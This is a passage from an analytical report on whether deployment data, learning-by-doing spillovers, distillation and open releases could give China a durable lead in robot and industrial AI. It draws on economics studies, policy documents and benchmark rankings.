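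Some of the most concrete steps concern data held by public institutions. In March 2025 the government opened a national platform that registers public data and connects sources run by local governments. Commercial users may have to pay, while use for the public benefit is free. The platform could help a company that wants traffic or weather records, but it doesn't provide access to data from private factories.

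The National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), a draft published in April, encourages the leading company in each supply chain to open its datasets to the rest of the industry. It also promotes "privacy-preserving computing", which lets others use data without seeing the raw records. That could ease worries about trade secrets, but it wouldn't make incompatible logs compatible. The plan calls for national standards on formats, labelling and quality to address that problem.

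The draft also calls for more specialist labellers. It proposes that universities teach labelling, industry experts register as labellers, and software produce a first set of labels for people to correct. Seven cities already run labelling pilots. The draft warns other regions against rushing to build low-quality copies of them, which suggests officials worry about paying for data that nobody uses.

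The draft also aims to create a market for data. Companies can already put qualifying data on their balance sheets, and the draft encourages them to sell subscriptions to datasets, swap datasets with each other or use them as collateral for loans. That could make companies less willing to share their factory logs freely, because a dataset that everyone has is worth little to a buyer or a lender.

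The draft from China's National Data Administration recommends supplementing factory records with simulated and model-generated data where real examples are scarce or expensive to collect. The agency evidently expects this synthetic data to fill some of the gaps, though Luong argues that it can't replicate what factories produce.

The government issued the final plan on 3 June 2026, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. The plan has the same six groups of measures as the draft (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions*, 2026).

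There is little evidence yet on how well any of this works. The draft's goals for 2028 are mostly to have "a number of" datasets, companies and successful applications, so officials could declare success with very few. Pilot groups for industrial data are due to be evaluated by the end of 2026, according to a Chinese government notice carried by GMT8 Press. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on national AI strategies, concludes that researchers still need to examine how China's plans work in particular industries and organisations. A better test than counting registered datasets would be whether a model trained on many companies' records outperforms one trained on a single company's records when both are used in a new factory.

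### What firms gained from police video

The best evidence that access to the Chinese state's data helps companies comes from facial recognition. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) examines whether firms that worked with police video went on to produce more software for commercial customers. For example, a firm might use street video to train a system that recognises the same person on different cameras, then adapt it to track shoppers in a store.

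The researchers identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and matched them with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. For 919 of the firms, the first government contract came from a public security agency, such as a local police department. The researchers couldn't see what data each firm received, so they counted how many high-resolution surveillance cameras per person the local authorities had bought by the date of the contract. They called a contract data-rich if that number was above the median and data-scarce if it was below.

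A police contract can also help a firm by bringing in money, prestige or political connections. To separate these benefits from the effect of data, Beraja and colleagues compared two groups of firms that both had police contracts:

effect of richer data = change after a data-rich contract − change after a data-scarce contract

They also allowed for permanent differences between firms and for industry-wide changes. They measured output by counting the software products and major upgrades that firms had registered with the industry ministry. They trained a neural network to classify each product as intended for government or commercial customers, based on its description.

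Three years after a data-scarce contract, firms had released about 5.8 more commercial products than just before it, compared with about 7.7 more after a data-rich contract. The difference of 1.9 products (margin of error roughly 0.8 to 2.9) equals 20% of the firms' output before the contract. The increase after a data-scarce contract was therefore about three-quarters as large as the increase after a data-rich one. But data-scarce contracts also gave firms some police data, so the difference doesn't capture the full value of having any.

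Data-rich contracts also led to 2.9 more government products, an increase of 52%. Extra work for the state therefore didn't crowd out commercial work. David Yang, one of the researchers, suggested to Harvard Magazine that this was because a firm can use the same algorithm in several products at once.

The firms that won data-rich contracts may have been better to begin with. They were older and had more capital. But before the contracts, the two groups' output wasn't growing at noticeably different rates, and the result held when the researchers accounted for the firms' age, funding and earlier output. It also held when they left out Beijing and Shanghai, and when they looked only at firms whose first contract was outside their home province, where political connections should matter less.

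Firms seem to have valued the data, because more of them bid for data-rich contracts and they offered lower prices. The researchers mention this as a sign that firms compete for such contracts, but it also fits Hagiu and Wright's model, in which a firm gives up money now to learn.

Part of the benefit could have come from learning how to handle large datasets. Firms with data-rich contracts also produced more software for storing and managing data. Beraja and colleagues tried to account for this by controlling for how much of that software each firm had produced before its contract. The effect on commercial products barely changed, which suggests that the data, or the algorithms trained on it, helped directly.

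The study is much weaker evidence about capability. A firm that packages one algorithm for shops, banks and offices may register three products without making the algorithm more accurate. Beraja and colleagues found an increase in software that analyses video, which is harder than analysing still pictures, but they didn't test how well the software worked. They also compared Chinese firms with each other, so they didn't measure how much police data helped China relative to other countries.

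The results offer some support for a lasting advantage. The difference in commercial products was about 0.8 after two years and 1.9 after three, so it was still growing when the study's main window ended. Three years isn't long enough to show whether firms with less data eventually caught up.

### From faces to factories

Facial recognition is unusually well suited to sharing data. People's faces are the same on the street and in a shop, so a model trained on police video can be useful to a retailer. Data on a welding robot's movements is much less useful for training a robot that packs shoes. Police may also have photographs with names attached, which can serve as labels. Factories have no equivalent national record of why each machine stopped.

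The police also don't compete with the shops that buy the software, whereas a car-parts company might reasonably refuse to help train a model that its competitors will use. The state could give firms access to police video because its own agencies collected it. Beraja and colleagues quote Li Keqiang, then China's premier, as saying in 2019 that government agencies controlled 80% of the country's data. But private companies hold much of the factory data, so the state has to persuade or compel them to share it.

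Beraja and colleagues expect similar effects where governments hold most of the data, such as maps and health records. But *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) noted that, outside facial recognition, institutional and technical problems still hindered data sharing between the Chinese state and private companies. The new data institutions may have reduced those problems since.

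State-owned companies with many similar sites come closest to the conditions that helped facial-recognition firms. A company that owns 50 battery plants with the same equipment can order them all to use the same data format and labels, and a model that works in one plant has a good chance of working in the others. The national training programme for humanoids takes this approach, asking state-owned companies to open workplaces and copy successful systems to similar sites. But the programme will collect its data from new robots with cameras and force sensors, not from the conventional robot arms already in China's factories.

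## Whether what is learned stays with the one who learned it

Even if China's new factory robots produce useful training data, rivals may benefit from it without running the robots. For decades, economists have studied industries where producers learn by doing, such as aircraft and memory chips. They have measured how much of a producer's experience helps its competitors and how much of it the producer later loses.

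### The learning curve

In 1936 the aircraft engineer T. P. Wright observed that the labour and materials needed to build a plane fell by a steady percentage each time total output doubled. Kenneth Arrow brought learning by doing into economic theory in 1962. The usual formula is

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n^(−b)

With b at 0.32, the cost falls by 20% per doubling, the figure that engineers took from Wright's work.

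Suppose a leader has made 8 million units and a rival 1 million. The rival is three doublings behind, so its cost is 1/0.8³, or 1.95, times the leader's.

If each firm also learns from the other's output, but only a third as much per unit as from its own, the leader's experience is worth 8.33 million units (8 plus a third of 1) and the rival's 3.67 million (1 plus a third of 8). The rival's cost is now only 30% higher than the leader's, although its output hasn't changed.

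| What a firm learns from a competitor's unit, compared with one of its own | Rival's extra cost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% |
| A tenth as much | 62% |
| A third as much | 30% |
| Two-thirds as much | 11% |
| Just as much | 0% |

A little leakage closes much of the gap because the leader has so much more experience to leak.

### Memory chips: a third as much from a competitor

The figure of a third comes from *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994), which followed 32 makers of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, through seven generations of chips from 1974 to 1992. Early in a generation's production, up to 90% of a factory's chips can be defective. Engineers adjust the process after each run, and the share can eventually fall below 10%.

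Firms keep their costs secret, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from market prices and each firm's share of sales, using a standard model of competition. They then estimated how much each source of output contributed to a firm's experience:

experience = own output + α × other domestic firms' output + γ × foreign firms' output

α and γ would both be 0 if firms learned only from their own work, and 1 if everyone learned equally from everyone. On average, α was 0.28 and γ was 0.32. Costs fell by about 20% for each doubling of experience.

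A firm that learns a third as much from a competitor's unit as from one of its own can still learn more from competitors in total when there are many of them. A firm with a tenth of world output would get a quarter of its experience from its own production and three-quarters from everyone else's.

The result across borders matters more for forecasts about China. α was not well above γ, as we would expect it to be if knowledge circulated mainly within a country. For two of the eight chips studied (one generation came in two versions), the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable domestic advantage, but for the other six they ruled out all but a small one. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found much the same for another type of memory chip. Firms learned mostly from their own production, and it made little difference whether the rest of their learning came from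 domestic or foreign competitors.

This counts against the idea that a region can keep a lead even if none of its firms does. Irwin and Klenow found that Japanese firms learned no faster than others, although many people at the time thought Japan had kept such a lead. The state-owned telephone company NTT had passed chip designs and production methods to several Japanese manufacturers, much as China now encourages robot consortia to share their models. Irwin and Klenow point out that a country subsidising its own chipmakers is partly paying for foreigners to learn. Gruber, however, saw some signs that Japanese firms learned faster and, for some generations of chip, benefited more from foreign firms' experience.

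Neither result shows how the knowledge spread. Engineers may have changed jobs or traded tips, or firms may have paid for the knowledge through joint ventures. If a follower pays the leader for what it learns, the leader keeps part of the benefit even while its technical lead shrinks.

The two studies differ on whether experience with one generation of chip helps with the next. Irwin and Klenow found a weak effect in two of seven generations of DRAM and none in the rest, so a leader would have had to win its advantage again every few years. Gruber found that learning carried over widely.

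### How producers lose what they learned

A leader can also lose experience without anyone else gaining it. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard examined the labour used to build each of the 250 L-1011 airliners that Lockheed produced between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours of work, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose, and were still climbing towards a second peak in 1980, even though Lockheed had more experience than ever by the usual measure, cumulative output.

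Lockheed's output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year as airlines' orders rose and fell. The company laid off workers in bad years and often couldn't get the same people back. Union seniority rules made the disruption worse, because a single vacancy could shift as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn. Lockheed also introduced a version of the plane with a shorter fuselage, and only about 70% of what workers knew from the earlier versions applied to it.

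Benkard replaced total past output with a stock of experience that fades:

experience this month = 0.96 × experience last month + planes built last month

A simple learning curve fits the first 112 planes but not the rest. A version that includes forgetting fits both the fall in hours and the later rise. In this version, only 61% of a stock of experience would survive a year without production. If a company built planes at a steady rate, its experience would level off at the equivalent of 25 months of output, however long it had been in business. A newcomer building at the same rate would have 39% as much experience as that company after one year and 77% after three. A newcomer building an eighth as many planes would never have more than an eighth as much experience. Forgetting therefore reduces the advantage of starting earlier, but not the advantage of producing more.

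Aircraft may be an extreme case. Earlier researchers also reported heavy forgetting at the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War, but Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used the original records in the National Archives and found much less forgetting.

How much a producer forgets probably depends on where it keeps its knowledge. Lockheed's workers got faster by repeating tasks, so the company lost their skill when they left. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, studied a car assembly plant where workers did much of the learning, but most of the knowledge didn't stay with them. The plant had systems for measuring and improving its productivity. If a worker reports that a door seal keeps slipping and an engineer changes the fixture, everyone who later does that job benefits,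 even if they never heard about the problem.

A robot fleet's records are more like the car plant's fixtures than the skill of Lockheed's workers. The records survive layoffs, and a company can use them to retrain its robots years later if the robots and products haven't changed too much. So a robot maker should lose less of what it learns than Lockheed did. But records are also much easier to copy than the skill a worker gains from twenty years of riveting.

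### Learning from a competitor's model

In AI, a follower can learn from the leader by questioning its model and training another on the outputs, which is called distillation. The word originally referred to a narrower technique, in which a student model learns to match the probabilities that a stronger teacher model assigns to each possible answer. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that developers now usually just collect the teacher's answers and train on those.

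For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 training examples in two languages to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes this and several similar projects. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

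In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to a memo from Fudan University. In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and made their development much faster and cheaper.

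China's foreign ministry called the accusation unfounded and credited the country's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The two governments are partly arguing about different things, because distillation is common and legal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models.

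The advisory is better evidence that distillation happened than that it was decisive, because it doesn't estimate how well any Chinese model would have performed without distillation. Its list of the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 is also puzzling. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in the second half of 2025, months after the original R1, so they could only have helped later versions.

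An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also treats it as one factor among several and argues that stopping it wouldn't hold Chinese labs back much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that stopping it would set labs back temporarily and hurt independent ones most, since large companies have their own data, such as ByteDance's video and Xiaomi's records of how people use its devices. If that's right, deployment data partly protects a follower from the loss of access to the leader's models.

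In a small experiment, *The Distillation Game* (2026) found that training a three-billion-parameter model on reasoning written by a stronger model helped it much more with easy maths problems than with hard ones. When trained only on questions and final answers, the model solved 3% of primary-school word problems. When trained on reasoning from one of three leading commercial models, it solved 52% to 55%. On much harder competition problems, the same change raised its score only from 11% to between 12% and 16%. Part of the gain on the easy problems may come from learning how to lay out an answer, since the model got fewer than 1% right before training. A larger model would probably have improved more on the hard problems.

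US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us." That is plausible for a company that only distils, but a follower can distil what the leader already does well and spend its own money on something new. A follower can also prevent a durable lead without getting ahead, by keeping the gap down to months.

Distillation gives a competitor some of the benefit of usage data but not the data itself. If a chatbot has learned from millions of conversations how to explain a tax form clearly, a competitor can collect its explanations and train on them, but can't see which ones left people confused. Similarly, outsiders could gather the suggestions made by Cursor's Tab feature, but not the record of which ones programmers accepted.

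Robot policies are harder to distil than chatbots. A rival would need to feed the policy many camera images and record the exact movements it output in response. Amazon doesn't offer outsiders that kind of access to its Robin arm. Someone who filmed the arm at work would get the path of the gripper but not the forces it applied or the grips the policy evaluated but didn't use. A robot maker that keeps its policy on its own machines should therefore lose less to distillation than a company that sells a chatbot's answers to the public.

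### What developers give away

Many developers publish what they have learned. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the benefit of its training data, whatever the source, and the developer can't take the model back. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) reports more than a billion downloads of Qwen models and quotes Kai-Fu Lee comparing Chinese labs to a study group in which everyone builds on everyone else's releases.

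What companies learn also crosses borders in both directions, as in memory chips. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, the American company whose tool Bridgewater used, trained its Inkling model partly on answers from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In robotics, the Chinese company AgiBot started its 16-robot experiment from a policy made by the American company Physical Intelligence.

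This channel could narrow. Before Moonshot began releasing open-weight models, its founder Yang Zhilin said that a company with the leading model would probably be irrational to give it away. Kotasthane and colleagues expect China to start restricting releases around late 2028, perhaps by delaying them abroad or limiting access to the most capable models. If so, less of what Chinese companies learn would spread this way, at a time when China had more to lose from sharing it.

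Chinese organisations also publish robot data. RoboMIND, a dataset from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, contains more than 300,000 recordings of two-armed robots performing over 700 tasks. *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (Zhang, 2026) reports 20 million downloads by the centre's own count. There are far fewer robotics researchers than that, so the count must include many repeated or automated downloads. Still, a start-up in Boston can train on the same recordings as one in Beijing.

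Most of the data that RoboMIND makes public did not come from deployment. Its makers recorded tasks in a training facility with about 150 robots, and no customer depended on the results. Companies have less reason to publish records of robots at work, because these may reveal a client's trade secrets. Public datasets therefore help a company that is behind get started, but they may not include the rare failures that it would need a large fleet to find.

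The same centre has also delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data to outside partners, about as much as AgiBot used in its largest joint training run, and more than 70% of its capacity serves industry clients. A robot maker that buys recordings from such a centre gets no lasting advantage if its competitors can buy them too. But GF Securities, a Chinese brokerage, estimates in an analysis cited by Zhang that practical robots will need 10 million hours or more. If that is even roughly right, the centre has delivered well under 1% of the data needed.

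Suppliers can also pass on what they learn from one customer to others without selling any data. For instance, Physical Intelligence can offer Ultra's competitors a model it improved with data from Ultra's packing robots. Ultra could ask for exclusivity, but would then give up what the supplier learns elsewhere.

### What people take with them

Staff also spread knowledge when they change jobs. Former employees of Fairchild Semiconductor helped found at least 29 American chip companies between 1955 and 1976. An engineer leaving Amazon couldn't lawfully take Robin's logs, but could remember that more varied picks improved the model when a larger dataset hadn't. That lesson might save a rival months of work, and it would be hard to stop anyone from using it.

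Pay draws AI researchers mostly towards America. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* puts early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at about twice DeepSeek's, after adjusting for the cost of living, and says that the great majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. This could help American labs learn more about Chinese methods than Chinese labs learn about American ones. This evidence is less relevant to factory technicians and robot installers, who know which cable wears out and how to prevent it. They are less likely to move abroad, and their knowledge may be hard to use outside their factory.

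### Whether know-how lasts longer than data

Another view of China's advantage, based on that kind of knowledge, is that production know-how and supplier networks last, while datasets leak or go stale. Chan's worry that American companies will struggle to manufacture robots at scale fits this view. A supplier network is harder and slower to copy than a file because makers of motors, gears, sensors and batteries have to invest at about the same time, each trusting that the others will too and that there will be enough customers.

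*Learning by Doing and Plant Characteristics* found that, at the plants it examined, informal knowledge from production raised productivity much more than formal knowledge from research spending. But learning passed more strongly between plants of different firms than between plants of the same firm, so know-how can be very valuable without staying in the company that developed it.

China's lead in solar panels is a useful test because few industrial leads are stronger. Kotasthane and colleagues cite the International Energy Agency's finding that China's share exceeds 80% at every stage of manufacturing.

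Earlier, however, solar know-how did not stay with the leaders. Bell Labs in New Jersey made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and Japanese and German companies were among the largest producers in the mid-2000s, but their experience did not keep them ahead. Chinese firms bought production equipment from Western suppliers, and Shi Zhengrong, who had trained in Australia, founded Suntech, one of the first big Chinese makers, in 2001. Since know-how spread to China through suppliers and staff, it could presumably spread out of China as well.

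Scale may be one reason this knowledge hasn't spread fast enough to matter. Suppose China has made four times as many panels as everyone else combined, and treat each side as one firm whose costs fall by 20% each time its experience doubles. If neither side learned from the other's panels, the others' costs would be 56% higher than China's. If each side learned a third as much from the other's panels as from its own, they would still be 22% higher. A buyer choosing between similar panels would have little reason to pay that much more. A moderate cost gap can therefore keep the follower's sales low, which slows its learning.

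Kotasthane and colleagues argue for another explanation: cheap state-directed capital led Chinese solar firms to build far more capacity than the market needed, which pushed prices below what foreign firms could match. Market share alone doesn't show how much of the Chinese firms' success came from cheap capital and how much from know-how. If it came mostly from cheap capital, a government willing to spend as much could build a competing industry.

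The battery industry suggests that money isn't always enough. The Swedish company Northvolt raised billions of dollars to build a European rival to the Asian battery makers, but it never produced cells anywhere near the volume it had planned, and it went bankrupt in March 2025. The know-how view predicts this kind of trouble in getting a new factory to work. But Northvolt also tried to expand into several projects at once, and demand for electric cars was weaker than it had expected, so its failure isn't a clean test of that view either.

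The solar case is stronger evidence for a lasting lead in cost and volume than for one in capability. For robots, low costs could still help build a lead in capability if cheap machines sell in large numbers and send their records back to their makers. The advantage from deployment would then outlast any particular dataset, because the leader would keep collecting new records after the old ones had leaked or gone out of date.

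But rivals can buy cheap hardware too. For example, the team, mostly from Nvidia, that trained a policy on human video used a Unitree robot in one of its tests. An American developer can buy Chinese robots, run its own policy on them and keep the records, provided neither government stops the sale and the robot's maker doesn't control the data. China's manufacturing know-how would then make data collection cheaper for its competitors too.

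## How to forecast the length of a deployment-data lead

A forecaster can convert a lead in data into a lead in years. The simplest calculation needs two numbers: how many times more data the leader has, and how fast both sides' data is growing.

### From a data ratio to years

Take the case where performance rises with the logarithm of data, so that every doubling adds the same number of points. The leader has k times as much data as the follower, and both collections grow by a factor of g each year. Then

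performance gap = points per doubling × log₂ k

time gap = ln k / ln g

where log₂ k is the number of doublings between the two sides. If the leader has ten times the data and both sides triple theirs every year, the time gap is 2.30 / 1.10, or 2.1 years. The follower always performs as well as the leader did 2.1 years earlier. At the 4.1 points per doubling that AgiBot's main robot averaged, the leader's success rate is about 14 points higher. Both gaps stay the same while the two collections grow at the same rate, so this lead lasts indefinitely but never gets longer.

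The follower can catch up only if its data grows faster than the leader's. If the leader starts with ten times as much data, and the follower's data quadruples every year while the leader's triples, the follower reaches the leader's present level in 1.7 years. But the leader's data also grows during that time, so the follower catches up only after ln 10 / ln(4/3), or about 8 years.

Several other changes alter either the growth rate or the data ratio that counts.

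| Change to the example | Data ratio that counts | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2.1 years |
| Both sides' data doubles each year instead of tripling | 10 | 3.3 years |
| Substitute data gives the follower a one-off fivefold gain | 2 | 0.6 years |
| Each side learns a tenth as much from the other's data as from its own | 5.1 | 1.5 years |
| Each side learns a third as much | 2.4 | 0.8 years |

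A boom in robot use can therefore shorten a lead, measured in years, without narrowing the performance gap. The fivefold gain helps a follower only if the leader doesn't get it too. The last row uses the spillover rate from memory chips, which may be quite wrong for robots.

The formula also assumes that only data improves the robots. If better methods add 10 points a year to everyone's success rate, on top of the 6.5 points that tripling the data adds at AgiBot's slope, the follower reaches the leader's present level in about 10 months. The leader is still 14 points ahead, but its lead is shorter in time because the follower gains those points faster.

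### Power laws, ceilings and stale data

If both sides follow the same performance curve and only data moves them along it, the follower is 2.1 years behind whether the curve is logarithmic or has another shape. With a power law, like the one in the peg-and-hole experiments, the leader's failure rate stays a constant fraction of the follower's, so the gap in percentage points shrinks as both improve.

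The shape of the curve does matter when the follower improves by some means other than collecting data. Suppose it invents a gripper that halves its failures. On the curve for the loosest peg, that is equivalent to having 2.6 times as much data, which cuts the time gap from 2.1 years to 1.2. On the curve for the tightest peg, it is equivalent to having 38 times as much, which puts the follower ahead. Where extra data reduces failures more slowly, matching the gripper's improvement takes more data, so the gripper makes up for more of the leader's data lead.

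The lead ends when the follower's robots are also as good as customers need. If that takes four times the leader's present data, the leader gets there in 1.3 years and the follower in 3.4. After 3.4 years, the leader's extra data no longer benefits those customers, though it might still help with new jobs.

Stale data changes the forecast less than one might expect. If the leader has ten times as much data as the follower and collects ten times as much new data, the ratio stays at ten as long as all data ages at the same rate. Ageing matters when the leader's advantage is mostly in old records. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's stock but now collects only twice as much, and its new records this year equal its whole existing stock. By the end of the year the ratio has fallen to 3.3, or to 2.7 if old records also lose half their value. Most of the fall comes from rapid growth,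 which soon makes old records a small part of the total.

The formula breaks down once collection stops growing, because a smaller follower whose records go stale may then never reach the leader's present stock.

### Known inputs and guesses

The ratio k is mostly a guess. China installs about nine factory robots for every one installed in the US and makes the great majority of humanoids, but neither count measures usable records. Generalist AI's 270,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers aren't deployment data, but they are a reason not to assume that China has more useful data.

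Growth is nearly as uncertain. Shipment figures for humanoids imply that sales in 2026 are running at between two and five times the 2025 rate, depending on whose count is used. Data may grow faster than shipments if robots work longer hours, or slower if buyers leave them idle.

Developers have measured how much more data improves performance for a few systems in the laboratory, but not for robots in commercial use near 99.9% reliability. Robot experiments also show that video of humans can replace some robot data, but they don't establish how many hours of video are generally needed to replace one hour of robot data.

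With a ratio between 2 and 10 and yearly growth between twofold and fivefold, the time gap is between five months and 3.3 years. That range seems about as narrow as the evidence allows, and it assumes that China is the leader. Forecasting a ten-year lead would require, for example, a much larger ratio or much slower growth. At 20% growth a year, a tenfold ratio gives a lead of 12.6 years.

### Measured gaps between language models

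Researchers have measured time gaps much more carefully for language models, usually between open-weight models and closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between each open-weight model's release and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when it came out a month earlier, and its lag had grown by a day every day since.

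Several flagship open-weight models since 2024 have come out two to six months behind the leaders. The followers have improved greatly in that time but are still months behind, much as the formula predicts for two sides that grow at the same rate.

Other estimates of the lag are similar. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, level with the closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months for the model's previous version.

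Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks each can complete. This matches the time-gap formula, since closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long (0.8 of a doubling) and their task length doubles every 5.5 months. But Mozilla finds that the task length of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months.

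None of this measures a lead in physical AI. The comparison isn't between countries, since both groups include American models, and private models may be further ahead than any public one. More importantly, public data and distillation help language-model developers catch up much more than they help robot developers. Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026) reports that speakers at Beijing's World Robot Conference blamed scarce data, among other things, for the slower progress of AI in robots. But their gap of at least five years is between robot AI and language models, so it doesn't measure one country's lead over another.

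### Whether China leads in robot policies

Published rankings of robot policies don't measure how many months apart China and the United States are, and they differ on which country is ahead. Nvidia and universities including Stanford and Berkeley developed RoboArena, a test of how well general policies work on real robots. Feng (2026) reported in *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking* that in June 2026 Spirit AI of Hangzhou became the first Chinese company to top it. Spirit's policy scored 1,924, against 1,881 for Nvidia's newest entry and 1,763 for one Nvidia had unveiled in February.

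Those scores allow a very rough estimate of how long Spirit's lead was. Nvidia's second entry came about four months after its first and scored 118 points higher. At that pace, Nvidia would need around six weeks to gain the 43 points by which Spirit led. Two entries from one company are weak evidence, but nothing here suggests a gap of years.

By late November an American model led a broader ranking. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into one index. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, general language models that control a robot by writing code, came first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot policy. A week later, 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026) reported that a policy from the Chinese company Manifold AI had taken first place on a simulated benchmark with a score of only 36 out of 100, ahead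 of entries from OpenAI, Nvidia and Physical Intelligence.

Playground measures progress by the odds that a policy outscores π0, a Physical Intelligence policy that led Playground's index in October 2024. The leader's odds doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September 2026. Over eight days in November, they rose from about 20:1 to 104:1, or 2.4 doublings. A rival still at 20:1 would need a year to reach 104:1 at the old pace and 12 weeks at the new one.

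Nine of the ten highest-ranked policies were less than three months old. That counts against durable leads, especially since the top two came from companies known for chatbots. But the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models control robots much better than their coding scores would predict, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon do only about as well as predicted. So Kimi may be further behind in robot control than in general ability, where it lags by about three months. Playground suspects that some labs have trained their models specifically for robot use, though the public results can't confirm it.

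Language models still have obvious weaknesses in physical work. On the hardest real-robot tasks in Playground's comparison, the best one finished one in ten, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on a simulated Unitree humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, but all the models together got five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes an October test in which four American language models beat dedicated policies at following instructions and understanding space, but a dedicated policy beat all four at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. Deployment data may matter more for these skills than for planning, which a language model can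 do for the robot.

### When robots build robots

Deployment could also produce a lead if robots make more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, is the best-known attempt to estimate how fast this could happen. They call it a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the process to start with AI directing human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers, and robot factories would build more robot factories. The world's robot population most recently took six years to double. They estimate that, with today's machines and abundant AI labour, the first doublings after full automation might take about a year, though elsewhere in the note they say "a few years".

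One of their two estimates starts from the value that American manufacturing adds each year, which is about half the value of its buildings and machines. If all that output went into new factories, the stock of buildings and machines would double in two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less. The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people, each earning $40,000 a year, would take five months. Including the cost of building new factories, and of building them quickly, raises that to one or two years. Savings on human planning and engineering bring it back to about one year.

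The doublings would then speed up as robots got cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar assume that when the cost of a robot halves, the growth rate doubles. They found no trustworthy learning curve for robots, so they used data from other industries and concluded that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If the cost fell 20% with each doubling, as it did in early aircraft production, this would take about three doublings. They put the shortest eventual doubling time at days or weeks, based partly on how fast fruit flies and rats breed.

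A country with nine times as many robots as its rival is 3.2 doublings ahead. By the time-gap formula, that is a lead of 19 years at the recent pace of doubling, or 3.2 years if the number of robots doubles every year.

How the lead changes depends on whether the countries learn from each other. Suppose the leader has eight times as many robots, and every three doublings double the growth rate. If each country learns only from its own production, the leader is further along the curve, so its robots at first double every six months while the follower's take a year. The leader has 23 times as many robots after 18 months and 108 times as many after another nine. The follower is still exactly three years behind, but those three years now represent a much larger difference in output. If everyone learns from everyone's production, both sides speed up together. The leader keeps its eightfold advantage,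 but the time gap shrinks from 18 months to nine, and then to less than five.

More factories would therefore be a big advantage at the start. Davidson and Hadshar expect existing plants to switch to making robots before anyone needs to build new ones, so a country with more car, motor and electronics plants would have more to convert. Getting the necessary AI first would help less, unless the lead were long. If the number of robots doubles every year, a three-month head start yields only 19% more of them. To offset a ninefold disadvantage, a country would need a head start of more than three years, or would need to be the only one with the tenfold gain from AI-directed labour for long enough to build on it.

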